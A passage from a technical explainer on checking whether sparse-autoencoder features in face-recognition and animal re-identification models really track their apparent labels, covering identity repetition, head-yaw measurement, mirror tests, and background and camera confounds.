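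Across all 16 features, the strongest sets contained 144 people on average and the weakest sets 196. Rot and colleagues describe 196 as close to what a random sample of 256 images would contain, and conclude that the features are not significantly more focused on identity than a random sample. This is doubtful because the dataset has 360,000 people, so a random 256 images should show almost 256 different people. For the average to fall to 196, at least one person would need more than 31,000 images in the dataset. The weakest images are therefore probably clustered too, which would make them a poor substitute for a random sample.

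The strongest sets contained an average of 52 fewer people than even the weakest sets, with a standard error of about 20 over the 16 features. The features differed widely. Five had at least 225 people in the strongest set, more than in their weakest set, while others had fewer than 75. The labels could still be correct. Few people in a celebrity dataset may wear a bindi, so the top images for a good bindi feature would have to repeat them. Checking this requires counting the bindi images in Glint360K and the people they show.

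Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about gorillas in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* They studied a vision model trained to recognise individual gorillas, using 45,232 images of 132 animals. They trained probes to detect sex and age from the model's internal activity, then identified the training images that contributed most to each probe. After adjusting for the number of images of each gorilla, they found that the most frequently selected individuals appeared 2 to 3 times as often as expected. Two types of probe gave the same top ten individuals. They conclude that the probes don't depend on memorised individuals, because memorisation would have produced a much stronger concentration.

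These images shaped a probe and were not top-activating images. For one of the two types, the selected images lie near the boundary between the classes, so they tend to be ambiguous cases rather than the clearest examples. Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, were enriched about 4 times among the images that shaped the sex probe. An enrichment of 2 to 3 is therefore not a benchmark for a top-activating set. Enrichment also cannot exceed one divided by the fraction of images selected, so a value of 3 is the maximum if the selection includes a third of the dataset but modest if it includes a hundredth.

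A second test supports the conclusion about memorisation more directly. Nolting and colleagues removed all images of one gorilla at a time and retrained the sex probe. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random image of one sex above a random image of the other, had peaked at 0.91. Removing a gorilla changed it by at most 0.016, and removing some of the most influential gorillas improved it. So an individual can be heavily over-represented without being necessary to what the probe learns.

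### When identity labels are missing

CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, is about the size of the invented dataset. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the internal representations that about 1,700 vision models produce for CelebA and other image collections. Its CelebA tables include 40 attributes, such as "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing_Hat", but no identities. Each row has a number that links it to the source collection, so the first step is to look for identity labels there.

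If the images have no identity labels, clustering can provide approximate ones. The researcher uses a separate face-recognition model to compute a template for each top image, compares every pair, and links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. Each group of linked images counts as one person. The threshold has to suit the model. Rot and colleagues give recognition thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, while Schlett and colleagues chose 0.40 for MagFace after inspecting examples.

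A threshold that works for comparing two photographs may be much too loose for a whole grid. Todorov and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of pairs showing different people match by mistake. With one photograph each of 100 different people, that would give about 50 false matches among the 4,950 pairs. The number is likely to be higher among top-activating images, because they resemble each other more than random images do. Everyone in the sunglasses grid has covered eyes, and many may share a sex, age or hairstyle.

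One false link between lookalikes can join two large groups. If it merges the person who appears 18 times with the person who appears 14 times, the number of same-person pairs rises from 272 to 524 and the effective number of people falls from 15.5 to 8.7.

Profiles tend to cause the opposite error because templates also reflect yaw, so a person's frontal and profile photographs may fall into separate groups. If the 18 images split into two groups of nine, the number of pairs drops to 191 and the effective number rises to 20.7. Covered eyes may add to the problem. Sun and colleagues found that DeepID2+ kept its accuracy above 90% with 40% of the face hidden, but that accuracy fell quickly beyond 50%, when the covering reached the eyes. Newer models are probably more robust.

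A practical safeguard is to cluster with both a strict and a loose threshold, inspect the pairs on which they disagree, and report both counts. The random draws for the baseline need to be clustered the same way, so that clustering errors affect both sides of the comparison.

The model under study is a poor choice for grouping the images by person. If it confuses two people, their templates lie close together, so both are likely to rank high for the same features. Clustering with those templates would then merge the two into one person who seems to appear unusually often. A model with a different design and different training data is less likely to confuse the same two people.

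Existing labels can have a similar problem. According to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge*, the Glint360K team used ArcFace, a recognition model, to clean the dataset's identity labels automatically. Photographs that are hard for ArcFace to match may therefore be missing or mislabeled.

Some repetition may reflect memorisation, because two of the four models that Todorov and colleagues examined had already learned to distinguish many of the people in the ranking. Those models were trained on MS1MV2, which *Partial FC* (2020) lists as one of the two sources of Glint360K. Repeating the count with people outside the training data would test for memorisation.

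### Duplicates and video frames

Some images of a person may be copies of the same photograph, so the count should be given both with and without copies. If one person's eighteen images are six photographs that each appear three times, removing the copies reduces the total number of same-person pairs from 272 to 134. Todorov and colleagues keep only one image per person when they check a label. This removes the repetition but also hides it, so the count has to be done before removing images.

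Copies can also make repetition look less common than it is. In C-MS-Celeb, Schlett and colleagues found 166,117 images with an exact or near duplicate under a different person's name. An identity count treats these copies as different people, even when the files contain the same photograph.

Schlett and colleagues looked for exact copies by comparing files, then for near duplicates using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. They repeated the search on aligned and cropped faces and found duplicates that the first search had missed. Some matches showed obviously different people, so they compared the faces with MagFace and discarded matches that scored below 0.40. They kept the best-quality image from most groups of near duplicates and removed 531,018 images from C-MS-Celeb in total. They also found photographs that appear in both C-MS-Celeb and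 CASIA-WebFace, another face dataset, so two datasets with different names may not provide independent evidence.

A hash can miss near-duplicate video frames, because a small movement of the head or camera can make neighbouring frames too different to match. Grouping frames by clip, or by recording time if the clip is unknown, is more reliable. The gorilla dataset had already been filtered for near-duplicate poses. The polar bear dataset that Nolting and colleagues used as an additional check has 138,363 images of 13 bears. Any large top set from it must repeat individuals, so counting separate clips is more informative than counting bears.

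## Measuring head yaw

Identity counts test one possible explanation for the sunglasses feature, that it responds to three particular people. Testing another, that it responds to turned heads, requires a head angle for every image. Three angles describe a head's orientation. *Yaw* is the left-right rotation of shaking the head, *pitch* is the up-down rotation of nodding, and *roll* is a tilt towards one shoulder. Yaw is zero when the face points at the camera and 90 degrees in full profile.

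The sign of yaw differs between sources. In *LFD* (2026), a dataset for face recognition with lensless cameras, faces turned to the left have positive yaw, while Parde and colleagues give a left profile as −90 degrees. "Left" can also mean the left of the picture or the left of the person in it, which are opposite directions. Before combining angles from two sources, a researcher can check whether the signs match by running both tools on one picture of a turned head.

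### Estimating yaw from an image

Landmark methods first locate fixed points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the line of the jaw. When the head turns, the nose moves towards one edge of the face and the points on the far side move closer together. Older methods fit a three-dimensional model of a head to these points and read off its rotation. Newer ones train a network to convert the positions into angles. *STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses either 68 points from a detector called FAN or 478 from one called FaceMesh. The method measures each point's position relative to the nose, scales the face to a standard size, and passes the points that move most between poses to a very small network.

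Pose networks estimate the angles directly from the pixels, without using landmarks. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used one such network, 6DRepNet, to get the angles for *FaithfulFaces*, a system for generating videos of a given person.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of its direction. In a common test, a method learns from 300W-LP, a large collection of photographs that software has rotated to new angles. It then estimates yaw on BIWI, which contains indoor recordings of 20 people, and AFLW2000, which contains varied photographs. Lindamulage and colleagues list these errors:

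| Method | Input | Yaw error on BIWI | Yaw error on AFLW2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6DRepNet | Pixels | 3.23° | 3.27° |
| WHENet | Pixels | 3.99° | 5.11° |
| TokenHPE | Pixels | 4.51° | 5.54° |
| STAG-Net with FaceMesh | Landmarks | 3.63° | 3.28° |
| STAG-Net with FAN | Landmarks | 2.86° | 4.20° |

An older landmark method from the software library Dlib had errors of 16.8 and 23.1 degrees on the same datasets, so the choice of tool matters. An error of three to five degrees makes little difference to an average over a hundred images if the same tool measures both the top-activating images and the dataset. But it will give a set of perfectly frontal faces an average absolute yaw of a few degrees instead of zero.

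Errors grow as the head turns. Lindamulage and colleagues say this is because most of the 300W-LP training images are close to frontal and a turned head hides some of its own landmarks. The averages in the table therefore understate the error for profiles, which matter most when a feature may be responding to yaw. Wide bands are safer than exact angles for such images. Parde and colleagues used five bands in their single-unit study: frontal (up to 18 degrees), near frontal (18 to 36), half profile (36 to 54), near profile (54 to 72) and profile (above 72).

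Some images get no yaw estimate because the detector fails on them. *GADS* (2025), which introduced another landmark method, reports that the FAN detector failed on 4.62% of the BIWI images, 6.55% of AFLW2000 and 13.86% of 300W-LP. The errors for STAG-Net exclude such failures. In a top-activating set, these failures could hide part of a pose effect. For example, if 93 of 100 images had an average absolute yaw of 27 degrees and the detector failed on seven profiles at 80 degrees, the true average would be about 31 degrees. Reports should give the number of failures alongside the average, for both the top set and the dataset.

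The test sets also have faults. Lindamulage and colleagues found 36 images in AFLW2000 with impossible angles, including a yaw of −351 degrees, and removed them before testing their method. Other studies may have included these images when calculating their errors on this dataset. Khan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bengal-HP_RU* that most people in existing head-pose datasets are of Western or East Asian origin, so the error for other groups is less certain.

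Sunglasses could also bias the yaw estimates, because they cover the landmarks around the eyes. If they do, a sunglasses grid will appear to differ in yaw from a dataset of mostly bare-eyed faces. Sorting a few dozen sunglasses pictures into the five bands by hand, without looking at the estimates, would show whether the estimates are biased.

### What alignment and cropping do to pose

Before a face-recognition model receives an image, software usually rotates, scales and crops it so that the eyes are always in the same place. A draft report on face images from NIST (2008), the US standards institute, illustrates a procedure that removes any roll and then crops the face at fixed multiples of the distance between the eyes. Rotating the image can remove roll because roll is a rotation in the plane of the picture. Yaw and pitch change which parts of the head are visible, so they remain after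 alignment.

Alignment can also turn yaw into a difference in size. As the head turns, the distance between the eyes in the image shrinks roughly with the cosine of the yaw. At 46 degrees it is about 0.7 times its frontal value, so software that fixes the distance between the eyes enlarges the face about 1.4 times. At 60 degrees the software doubles the face's size and may cut off the chin. A feature that seems to respond to large faces or missing chins could be responding to a consequence of yaw. The effect should be smaller if alignment also uses the nose and corners of the mouth.

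Yaw is best measured on the original photograph or a generous crop. Wang and colleagues enlarged the box around each face by a factor of 1.5 because this gave more accurate angles. Roll has to be measured before alignment, because alignment removes almost all of it.

### Which numbers to report

The *signed mean* is the ordinary average of the yaw values, in which left and right cancel out. *Mean absolute yaw* ignores the direction and measures how far the heads are turned. The standard deviation of the signed values gives their spread. A standardised difference then relates the top set to the dataset:

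d = (mean absolute yaw in the top set − mean absolute yaw in the dataset) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of absolute yaw in the dataset. A value of 1 means the heads in the top set are turned one standard deviation further from frontal than those in the dataset, and a negative value means they are closer to frontal.

Four invented features show why one number isn't enough. In their dataset, mean absolute yaw is 14 degrees, s is 13 degrees, and heads turn left as often as right.

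| What the feature prefers | Signed mean | Mean absolute yaw | Spread | d | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular pose | 0° | 14° | 19° | 0 | Same as the dataset |
| Frontal faces | 0° | 5° | 6° | −0.7 | One narrow peak at zero |
| One profile | −60° | 60° | 10° | 3.5 | One peak at −60° |
| Both profiles | 0° | 60° | 61° | 3.5 | Peaks at −60° and 60° |

The feature for both profiles has the same signed mean as the feature with no preference. Mean absolute yaw distinguishes those two but is the same for one profile as for both. A histogram distinguishes all four and can also show a mixture. An average of 27 degrees could come from a hundred heads all turned by about 27 degrees, or from forty near 46 and sixty near 14.

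Many networks do represent the two profiles alike. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, showed AlexNet, a network trained to classify everyday objects, three-dimensional models of faces and other objects from nine angles between −90 and 90 degrees. For each layer and object, they measured how much the layer's activity differed between every pair of views, which gives a nine-by-nine table D. Their index of mirror symmetry is the correlation between this table and its left-right reflection:

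index = correlation of D(j, k) with D(j, 10 − k)

D(j, k) is the difference between views j and k, and view 10 − k is the mirror image of view k. The index is high if a layer responds differently to frontal views and profiles but similarly to left and right views, and near zero if it responds the same way at every angle. For faces, the index was below 0.1 in all of AlexNet's convolutional layers, which preserve spatial position, and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards.

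Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training on symmetrical objects leads the convolutional layers to respond to a mirrored image with a mirrored pattern of activity. The next layer combines activity from all positions, so it can't distinguish a pattern from its reflection. They found the same symmetry in VGGFace, a face-recognition network, and several other convolutional networks, but not in a vision transformer. The index describes whole layers, so it doesn't show how many individual features respond to both profiles. But a feature that responds to both can have a signed mean yaw of zero, so a zero mean is weak evidence that pose has no effect.

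### Three people and 37 images

In the sunglasses example with 63 people, mean absolute yaw is 27 degrees in the top 100 and 14 degrees in the dataset. With s still at 13 degrees, d is 1.0, which looks like a strong preference for turned heads. After keeping one image per person, mean absolute yaw falls to 16 degrees and d falls to 0.15.

The 37 removed images all show the three most frequent people. Their average follows from the other two:

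(100 × 27 − 63 × 16) / 37 ≈ 46 degrees

If the three remaining images of these people are turned about as far, the other sixty people average 14.5 degrees, almost the same as the dataset. So most of the apparent pose effect came from three people. The small remaining difference may also be unrelated to the feature, because people in sunglasses may face the camera less often than others. If the dataset's 4,000 sunglasses pictures also average 16 degrees, that would fully account for the difference.

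Treating the hundred images as independent hides this problem. Their absolute yaw has a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 degrees, and a 95% interval of 23 to 31. That interval is far above the dataset's 14 degrees. But 40 of the images show only three people, so they aren't 40 independent observations. The calculation should therefore resample people:

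1. Draw 63 people at random from the 63 in the top set, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the top-set images of each person drawn, counting them twice if the person came up twice.
3. Calculate mean absolute yaw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If the three people average 46 degrees each and the strangers' values have a standard deviation of 13, the interval is roughly 15 to 34 degrees. About one draw in 22 includes none of the three people, and its average falls to that of the strangers. The lower end is therefore close to the dataset's average of 14 degrees. The interval is only approximate because so few people produce the effect. For the set with one image per person, the interval is about 12 to 20 degrees, which includes the dataset's average.

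Yaw may still have an effect. The feature may respond to the three people themselves, whom photographers may usually catch from the side, or it may respond to turned heads. The third person's images can help distinguish these explanations, because only eight of the 20 are in the top set. If the other twelve also average 46 degrees, yaw doesn't explain why the eight ranked higher. If the twelve are mostly frontal, yaw probably matters, at least for this person. A fuller test compares images within the same yaw band.

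### Pose information in face templates

Hill and colleagues could read yaw from the templates of rendered heads. Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2017) had already done so with ordinary photographs and video frames in *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*. They took templates from two recognition networks for 24,502 images from a collection of 500 people, trained a linear model to predict absolute yaw from 18,000 of the templates, and tested it on the rest. Over 20 random splits, the average error was 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 for the other. The templates also predicted whether a head was within 8 degrees of level, with 77.0% and 71.5% accuracy. These accuracies are less impressive because most of the heads were close to level, so always guessing "level" would have been right more than half the time.

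These splits allowed the same person to appear in both training and test images. In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, the published version of the single-unit study, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) used different people for training and testing. They trained a linear model on images of 3,231 people, used it to predict yaw for 300 others, and repeated this until every image had a prediction. The error was 7.35 degrees with all 512 units, but predictions from 32 randomly chosen units were no better than chance. In both studies the "true" yaw came from another network, Hyperface, so Hyperface may have caused some of the error.

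Individual units carried very little information about head yaw. Although 54.7% of them distinguished between the five yaw bands, viewpoint explained only 1.8% of the variance in the most sensitive unit. The full template predicts yaw quite well, but someone labelling single units from their top-activating images would probably conclude that the network ignores pose.

The 2021 study also analyzed the templates' principal components, which are directions ordered by how much of the variation between templates they account for. Information about identity was mostly in the first 150 components, gender between the 150th and 200th, and viewpoint beyond the 200th. Pose is therefore largely encoded in separate directions, even though each unit carries little information about it. An SAE feature is also a direction, so it could follow yaw much more closely than any unit does. But the viewpoint directions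 account for little of the variation, and SAE training may not learn features for them because it rewards accurate reconstruction. The single-unit results therefore don't show how common yaw features are in an SAE.

The effect of pose also depends on who is in the picture. For 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images each, the 2017 study tested whether each of one network's 320 units responded differently to the two views. The results varied mainly by person, although Parde and colleagues had expected some units to be sensitive to viewpoint for everyone and others for no one. For one person, 55.3% of the units separated frontal from profile images, compared with about 10% for the singer Bono and 2.5% for George W. Bush. They suggest that Bono's figure is low because his tinted sunglasses are easy to detect from any angle. Some of the other units may have responded differently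 to the two views, but by too little to detect with so few images. Still, a yaw effect that comes mainly from images of three people may not hold for other people.

The clearest example of components that go with particular poses comes from *FaithfulFaces*. To keep a face recognisable as the head turns, the system describes each face as a weighted combination of 4,096 learned vectors, which it calls a dictionary. Wang and colleagues sorted their face images into five poses and recorded the ten dictionary elements with the largest weights for each image. Certain elements came up consistently:

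| Pose | Yaw | Pitch | Frequently activated elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | −25° to 25° | −25° to 25° | 3, 562, 2806 |
| Left profile | 30° to 90° | −25° to 25° | 4, 2264 |
| Right profile | −30° to −90° | −25° to 25° | 851, 1954 |
| Looking up | −25° to 25° | 30° to 90° | 2, 704, 1856 |
| Looking down | −25° to 25° | −30° to −90° | 1358, 3267 |

Some such elements are unsurprising, because the system receives yaw, pitch and roll from 6DRepNet as part of its input, while a face-recognition model receives only the image. Wang and colleagues also chose the poses first and then looked for matching elements, which is the reverse of inferring a pose from a feature's grid of top-activating images. An element that is active on most left profiles could also be active on many other images, so "left profile" isn't yet a safe label for element 4. Ranking all the images by their weight for element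 4 and measuring their yaw would test that label.

Nobody seems to have published the distribution of yaw in the top-activating images for individual features. The nearest equivalent for SAE features is Rot and colleagues' comparison of yaw in the strongest and weakest images. Researchers therefore have no typical value of d to help them judge whether a particular feature is unusual. They can estimate one by calculating d for a few hundred other features of the same SAE, with one image per person.

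### The mirror test

Flipping an image horizontally makes a left-facing head face right without removing the sunglasses. If a feature responds more strongly to heads turned one way, flipping its images should change the activation. The test uses three groups of pictures containing the proposed concept: heads turned to the side most common in the grid, heads turned to the other side, and frontal heads. The researcher records the feature's activation on each picture before and after flipping.

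Suppose the sunglasses feature's average activation falls from 8.0 to 3.0 when images of heads turned to the right are flipped horizontally. For heads turned to the left, it rises from 3.1 to 7.8, and for frontal heads it goes from 6.0 to 5.8. The feature then depends on the image's left-right orientation. If the average barely changes in all three groups, the feature doesn't clearly depend on that orientation.

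The pictures should come from the whole range of activation. The top images activate the feature so strongly partly because everything about them happens to suit it, so almost any change will lower their activation on average. Including heads turned the other way helps guard against mistaking this drop for a yaw preference, because a real preference should make their activation rise.

A change in activation after flipping an image horizontally doesn't prove that yaw is the cause, because flipping also reverses the lighting direction, the hair parting, any lettering and the background layout. If heads turned to the right are usually lit from the same side, the test can't separate yaw from lighting. Flipping frontal faces with strong light from one side can help separate them, because it reverses the light and leaves yaw near zero.

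If mirroring an image leaves the activation unchanged, the feature may still depend on pose. For example, it may respond equally to both profiles, or only to frontal faces. Only comparing frontal heads with turned ones can reveal such features. Mirroring is also a poor test of whether the feature depends on the identities of the three people, since a recognition model normally still matches a mirrored photograph to the same person.

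For some models the result is fixed in advance. The network in the 2021 study processes each image twice, once as it is and once flipped, and averages the two results:

t(x) = ½ (g(x) + g(x′))

Here x is the image, x′ its mirror image, g the network's output and t the final template. Swapping x and x′ leaves t unchanged, so flipping the image doesn't change the activation of any feature computed from t. This is why Parde and colleagues could only predict absolute yaw. The two networks in the 2017 study give a similar result because their preprocessing mirrors every face that looks left. Comparing the template of one clearly turned head with that of its mirror image shows whether a model does something like this. If the templates are identical, the test has to use either the network's output before averaging or images that have skipped the automatic mirroring.

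## Checking lighting, background and image source

People mostly wear sunglasses outdoors, so the top-activating images of a sunglasses feature are likely to share bright light and outdoor backgrounds. They may also come from the same photo agency or the same kind of camera. A feature could respond to any of these, and some are hard to see in a grid of images.

### Properties to record

Open Face Image Quality (OFIQ), a software framework for assessing face photographs, measures several of these properties automatically. Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb (2026), in *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards*, list ten of its measures that concern how a picture was taken, including brightness, exposure, sharpness and compression. A fuller record for a set of faces would also cover the scene and the source:

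| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Average luminance of the visible skin |
| Uneven light | Luminance of the left cheek minus that of the right |
| Colour cast | Average red, green and blue values |
| Blur | Sharpness score |
| Resolution | Height of the face in pixels in the original file |
| Compression | JPEG quality or a compression-artefact score |
| Background | Plain, indoors, outdoors or crowd |
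| Crop | Share of the image that the face fills; whether hair or chin is missing |
| Watermark or text | Present or absent, and where |
| Source | Website, event, photographer and camera model |

Dark lenses lower the average brightness of a face, so the table uses the brightness of the skin. Similarly, Grote and colleagues masked the text on identity cards because a block of text can look like a shadow. Skin tone affects brightness too, but its effect largely cancels out when OFIQ compares one cheek with the other to detect uneven light. This comparison misses light from above or below. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) describes a standard that also includes the forehead and chin. None of these comparisons works well in profile, where one cheek is hidden.

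Blur, resolution and compression need the original file, because aligning and resizing a face changes all three.

### Comparing the top images with a baseline

The standardised difference used for yaw works equally well for a numerical attribute such as brightness. The equivalent for a category such as "outdoors" is enrichment. Both calculations should use one image per person.

Suppose 44 of the 63 people in the second sunglasses example are outdoors, or 70%, compared with 30% of the people in the dataset. Sunglasses alone could explain most of this 2.3-fold enrichment, without any preference for outdoor scenes. If 65% of the dataset's sunglasses wearers are outdoors, the enrichment relative to them is only 1.1. With 63 images, the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 59% to 81%, which includes 65%, so the sample gives no sign that outdoor sunglasses pictures rank higher than indoor ones.

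Checks of ten properties across thousands of features need the same correction for multiple tests as the identity counts.

### Traces of the camera and the file

Cameras and image-processing software leave traces that people may not notice but models can pick up. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 general image models by training linear classifiers on each model's internal representations to predict how an image had been processed. For some CLIP-type models, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing.

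Testing whether models can identify the camera is harder, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the middle 95% of each picture, leaving almost nothing recognisable. All the CLIP-type models still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces also affect which images lie close together. With complete pictures, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP model came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with at most 58% in the models trained without text. Some of this may reflect subject matter. But because neighbours tend to have similar ranks for a given feature, a grid of top-activating images can be full of smartphone pictures even if the feature encodes something else.

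The study did not include face-recognition models, so it is unclear how strongly they retain such traces. A simple check is to save all the images at the same low resolution and JPEG quality, then rank them again. If the top images change a lot, the feature probably depends on fine detail or on how the files were processed earlier. If they don't, some traces may still have survived, since recompressing an image doesn't fully erase the effects of earlier compression.

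### Finding patterns that aren't on the list

Clustering can reveal a shared property that nobody thought to measure. One way is to mix the 63 top images with 63 random pictures of other people in sunglasses, embed them all with a separate model such as CLIP, and group similar pictures without using the activations. A cluster made up mostly of top images is worth inspecting. The random pictures matter because any collection of photographs will form clusters.

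The clusters may reflect parts of the images that have no effect on the feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by cropping each top image to the area that contributes to the neuron's activation. Clustering both the full and the cropped images is more informative than clustering either set alone, because a beach that appears only in the full images probably has little influence on the feature.

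Another method, SpRAy, clusters heatmaps instead of pictures. A heatmap estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output, so images the model handles similarly should have similar heatmaps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to face photographs from CelebA and usually made it bolder when the person was smiling. Heatmaps clearly showed that a classifier trained to detect smiles had learned to use the watermark and, for some pictures, ignored the mouth completely.

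The heatmaps should explain the feature's activation instead of a classifier's output. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly with complex properties and very small groups, so it could miss a watermark on three images out of a hundred. Pixel heatmaps are also poor at separating properties that cover the same area, such as a background's texture and colour. Relevance scores from a deeper layer may separate them better.

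### Polar bears and their enclosures

Testing on new individuals can be insufficient when the image source is closely correlated with the concept. Nolting and colleagues had this problem when they trained probes to detect the sex of polar bears from a re-identification model's activity. The videos, described in *PolarBearVidID* (Zuerl, Dirauf and colleagues, 2023), show nine females and four males in six zoos. Berlin and Vienna each had two females and no males. Camera position and background were the same for all the bears in a zoo, so a probe could learn to classify a bear in Berlin as female from the enclosure alone.

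Nolting and colleagues first left out one bear at a time, training the probe on the other twelve and testing it on the one left out. But when they left out Tonja, the training set still contained Hertha, the other Berlin bear. The probe could learn to associate the enclosure in Hertha's images with females, and so correctly label Tonja as female from her surroundings.

The shortcut works only for the four bears in Berlin and Vienna. Nuremberg, Neumünster and Karlsruhe each had one male and one female, so when either bear is left out, the enclosure predicts the wrong sex. In Hannover, which had two females and a male, it predicts the wrong sex for the male and doesn't help with the females. If every bear counted equally, a probe using only the enclosure would have an AUROC of about 0.22, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The enclosure therefore can't explain a high score by itself, but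 it could raise the score of a probe that also uses the bears' appearance.

Leaving a whole zoo out of training removes this shortcut, because the probe never sees the test enclosure. The probe could still benefit from the background if two all-female enclosures looked alike. This is plausible, since Zuerl and colleagues found that their re-identification models confused bears from different zoos more often when Berlin or Vienna was involved.

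With one zoo left out, the sex probe's AUROC peaked at a perfect 1.0, but the test set contained only two bears. They must have been a male and a female, since AUROC can't be calculated for one sex. A probe with no information about sex would rank two bears correctly half the time. Thousands of video frames don't change this, because a difference in size, age or fur colour between the two bears could separate every frame. Even a perfect ranking of the sexes within each of the four zoos with both sexes would happen by chance about once in 24 attempts. Nolting and colleagues call the result preliminary.

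The same problem can arise with faces if many of the people in a dataset come from one event or website, which is another reason to test a label on images from a different source.

### The nursing infant

An incidental cue can also be in the foreground. Nolting and colleagues made heatmaps for the sex probe they had trained on gorillas. In most images, the heatmaps highlighted the face and the parts of the body that differ between the sexes. In pictures of females nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant too. Only females nurse, so a nursing infant is a good clue to the adult's sex, but it isn't a property of the adult's body. A probe that depends on it could fail on females without young.

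Nolting and colleagues describe the infant as a potential shortcut, and the heatmaps don't support a stronger claim. Many of the test images had nearly identical heatmaps because the model represents them similarly, so fifty heatmaps that highlight the face aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. The steering experiment indicates that the model uses the sex direction, but it doesn't show whether the infant contributes to that direction. Comparing the probe's scores for the same female with and without her infant would test the shortcut more directly.

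Heatmaps could also miss black sunglasses entirely, because a common method measures relevance relative to black, which gives black pixels a relevance of zero. To avoid this with gorillas, which are also dark, Nolting and colleagues measured relevance relative to each image's average colour instead.

### How background gets into features and probes

Dreyer and colleagues used their method, SemanticLens, to look for features tied to incidental concepts in ResNet50v2, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They labelled each neuron by comparing the CLIP representation of its top images with written descriptions, then calculated how much each neuron contributed to a given class. Neurons for horns and fur contributed to the class "ox", but so did neurons for palm trees, carts, watermarks and Indian people. All 26 other classes they examined also relied partly on incidental or background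 concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

These labels come from top-activating images and could be wrong, so Dreyer and colleagues also tested the classifier on generated pictures without an ox. Palm trees, carts or Indian people alone rarely produced as high a score as a real ox. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among the classifier's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. Testing cues one at a time can therefore miss cues that matter in combination.

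A network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer, had neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 neurons tied to such cues did little to reduce the network's reliance on them. After the removal, adding a red tint to clean images still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by over 20%. The network presumably detected redness through other neurons as well, so finding one "red skin" feature doesn't reveal everything a model does with red skin.

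Probes can learn to detect background even when every training label is correct. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on the activity of ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. Average accuracy was 81%. For each object, they then trained a second probe to recognise images that the first had wrongly marked as containing it. The second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy, although none of its training images contained the object. It could only have learned things that tend to accompany the object, such as roads for cars.

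The reason is that a probe trained on whole images only has to get the total right. The contribution of each position in the image is

contribution(h, w) = Σ v(c, h, w) × z(c, h, w)

where z(c, h, w) is the activity of channel c at height h and width w, v is the probe's weight for it, and the sum runs over all channels. The probe adds the contributions from every position, so evidence from the road counts as much as evidence from the car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained segmentation probes, which use outlines of the objects and learn to make the contributions high on the object and low elsewhere. They tested both types on the original images and on images with random backgrounds. Some probes used the same weights at every position, so that they couldn't treat one corner of the image as special.

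| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of positive contributions on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Whole image, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the whole-image probes lost most of their advantage over guessing when the background changed. The segmentation probes lost much less, but they started from lower accuracy and were never good detectors. Outlines reduce the influence of the background but don't ensure that a probe captures the whole concept.

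Top-activating images were less useful than heatmaps for finding these problems. For example, some probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky. A person looking at a grid of building images is unlikely to notice this.

### Jaguars with and without their background

Putting an animal and its surroundings in separate images makes it easier to judge how much the background can reveal about identity. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, using photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal. The dataset has 1,895 training images and 371 test images. For each test image, they made a cutout of the jaguar and a background image in which a generative model had replaced the jaguar with vegetation.

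They used each test image to search the other 370 for the same jaguar. The score, mean average precision (mAP), is 1 if all the correct matches rank first. They averaged it by jaguar so that frequently photographed animals didn't dominate, then divided the score for backgrounds by the score for cutouts:

ratio = mAP / mAP(jaguar only)

Among 16 models without extra training on the jaguars, the ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. Three models identified jaguars better from the background than from the animal:

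| Model | Jaguar only | Background only | Ratio | Ratio with the jaguar blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 (wildlife) | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DINOv3-ViT (general) | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| EfficientNetV2-M (general) | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| meFeM-B (faces) | 0.198 | 0.223 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| I-JEPA (general) | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

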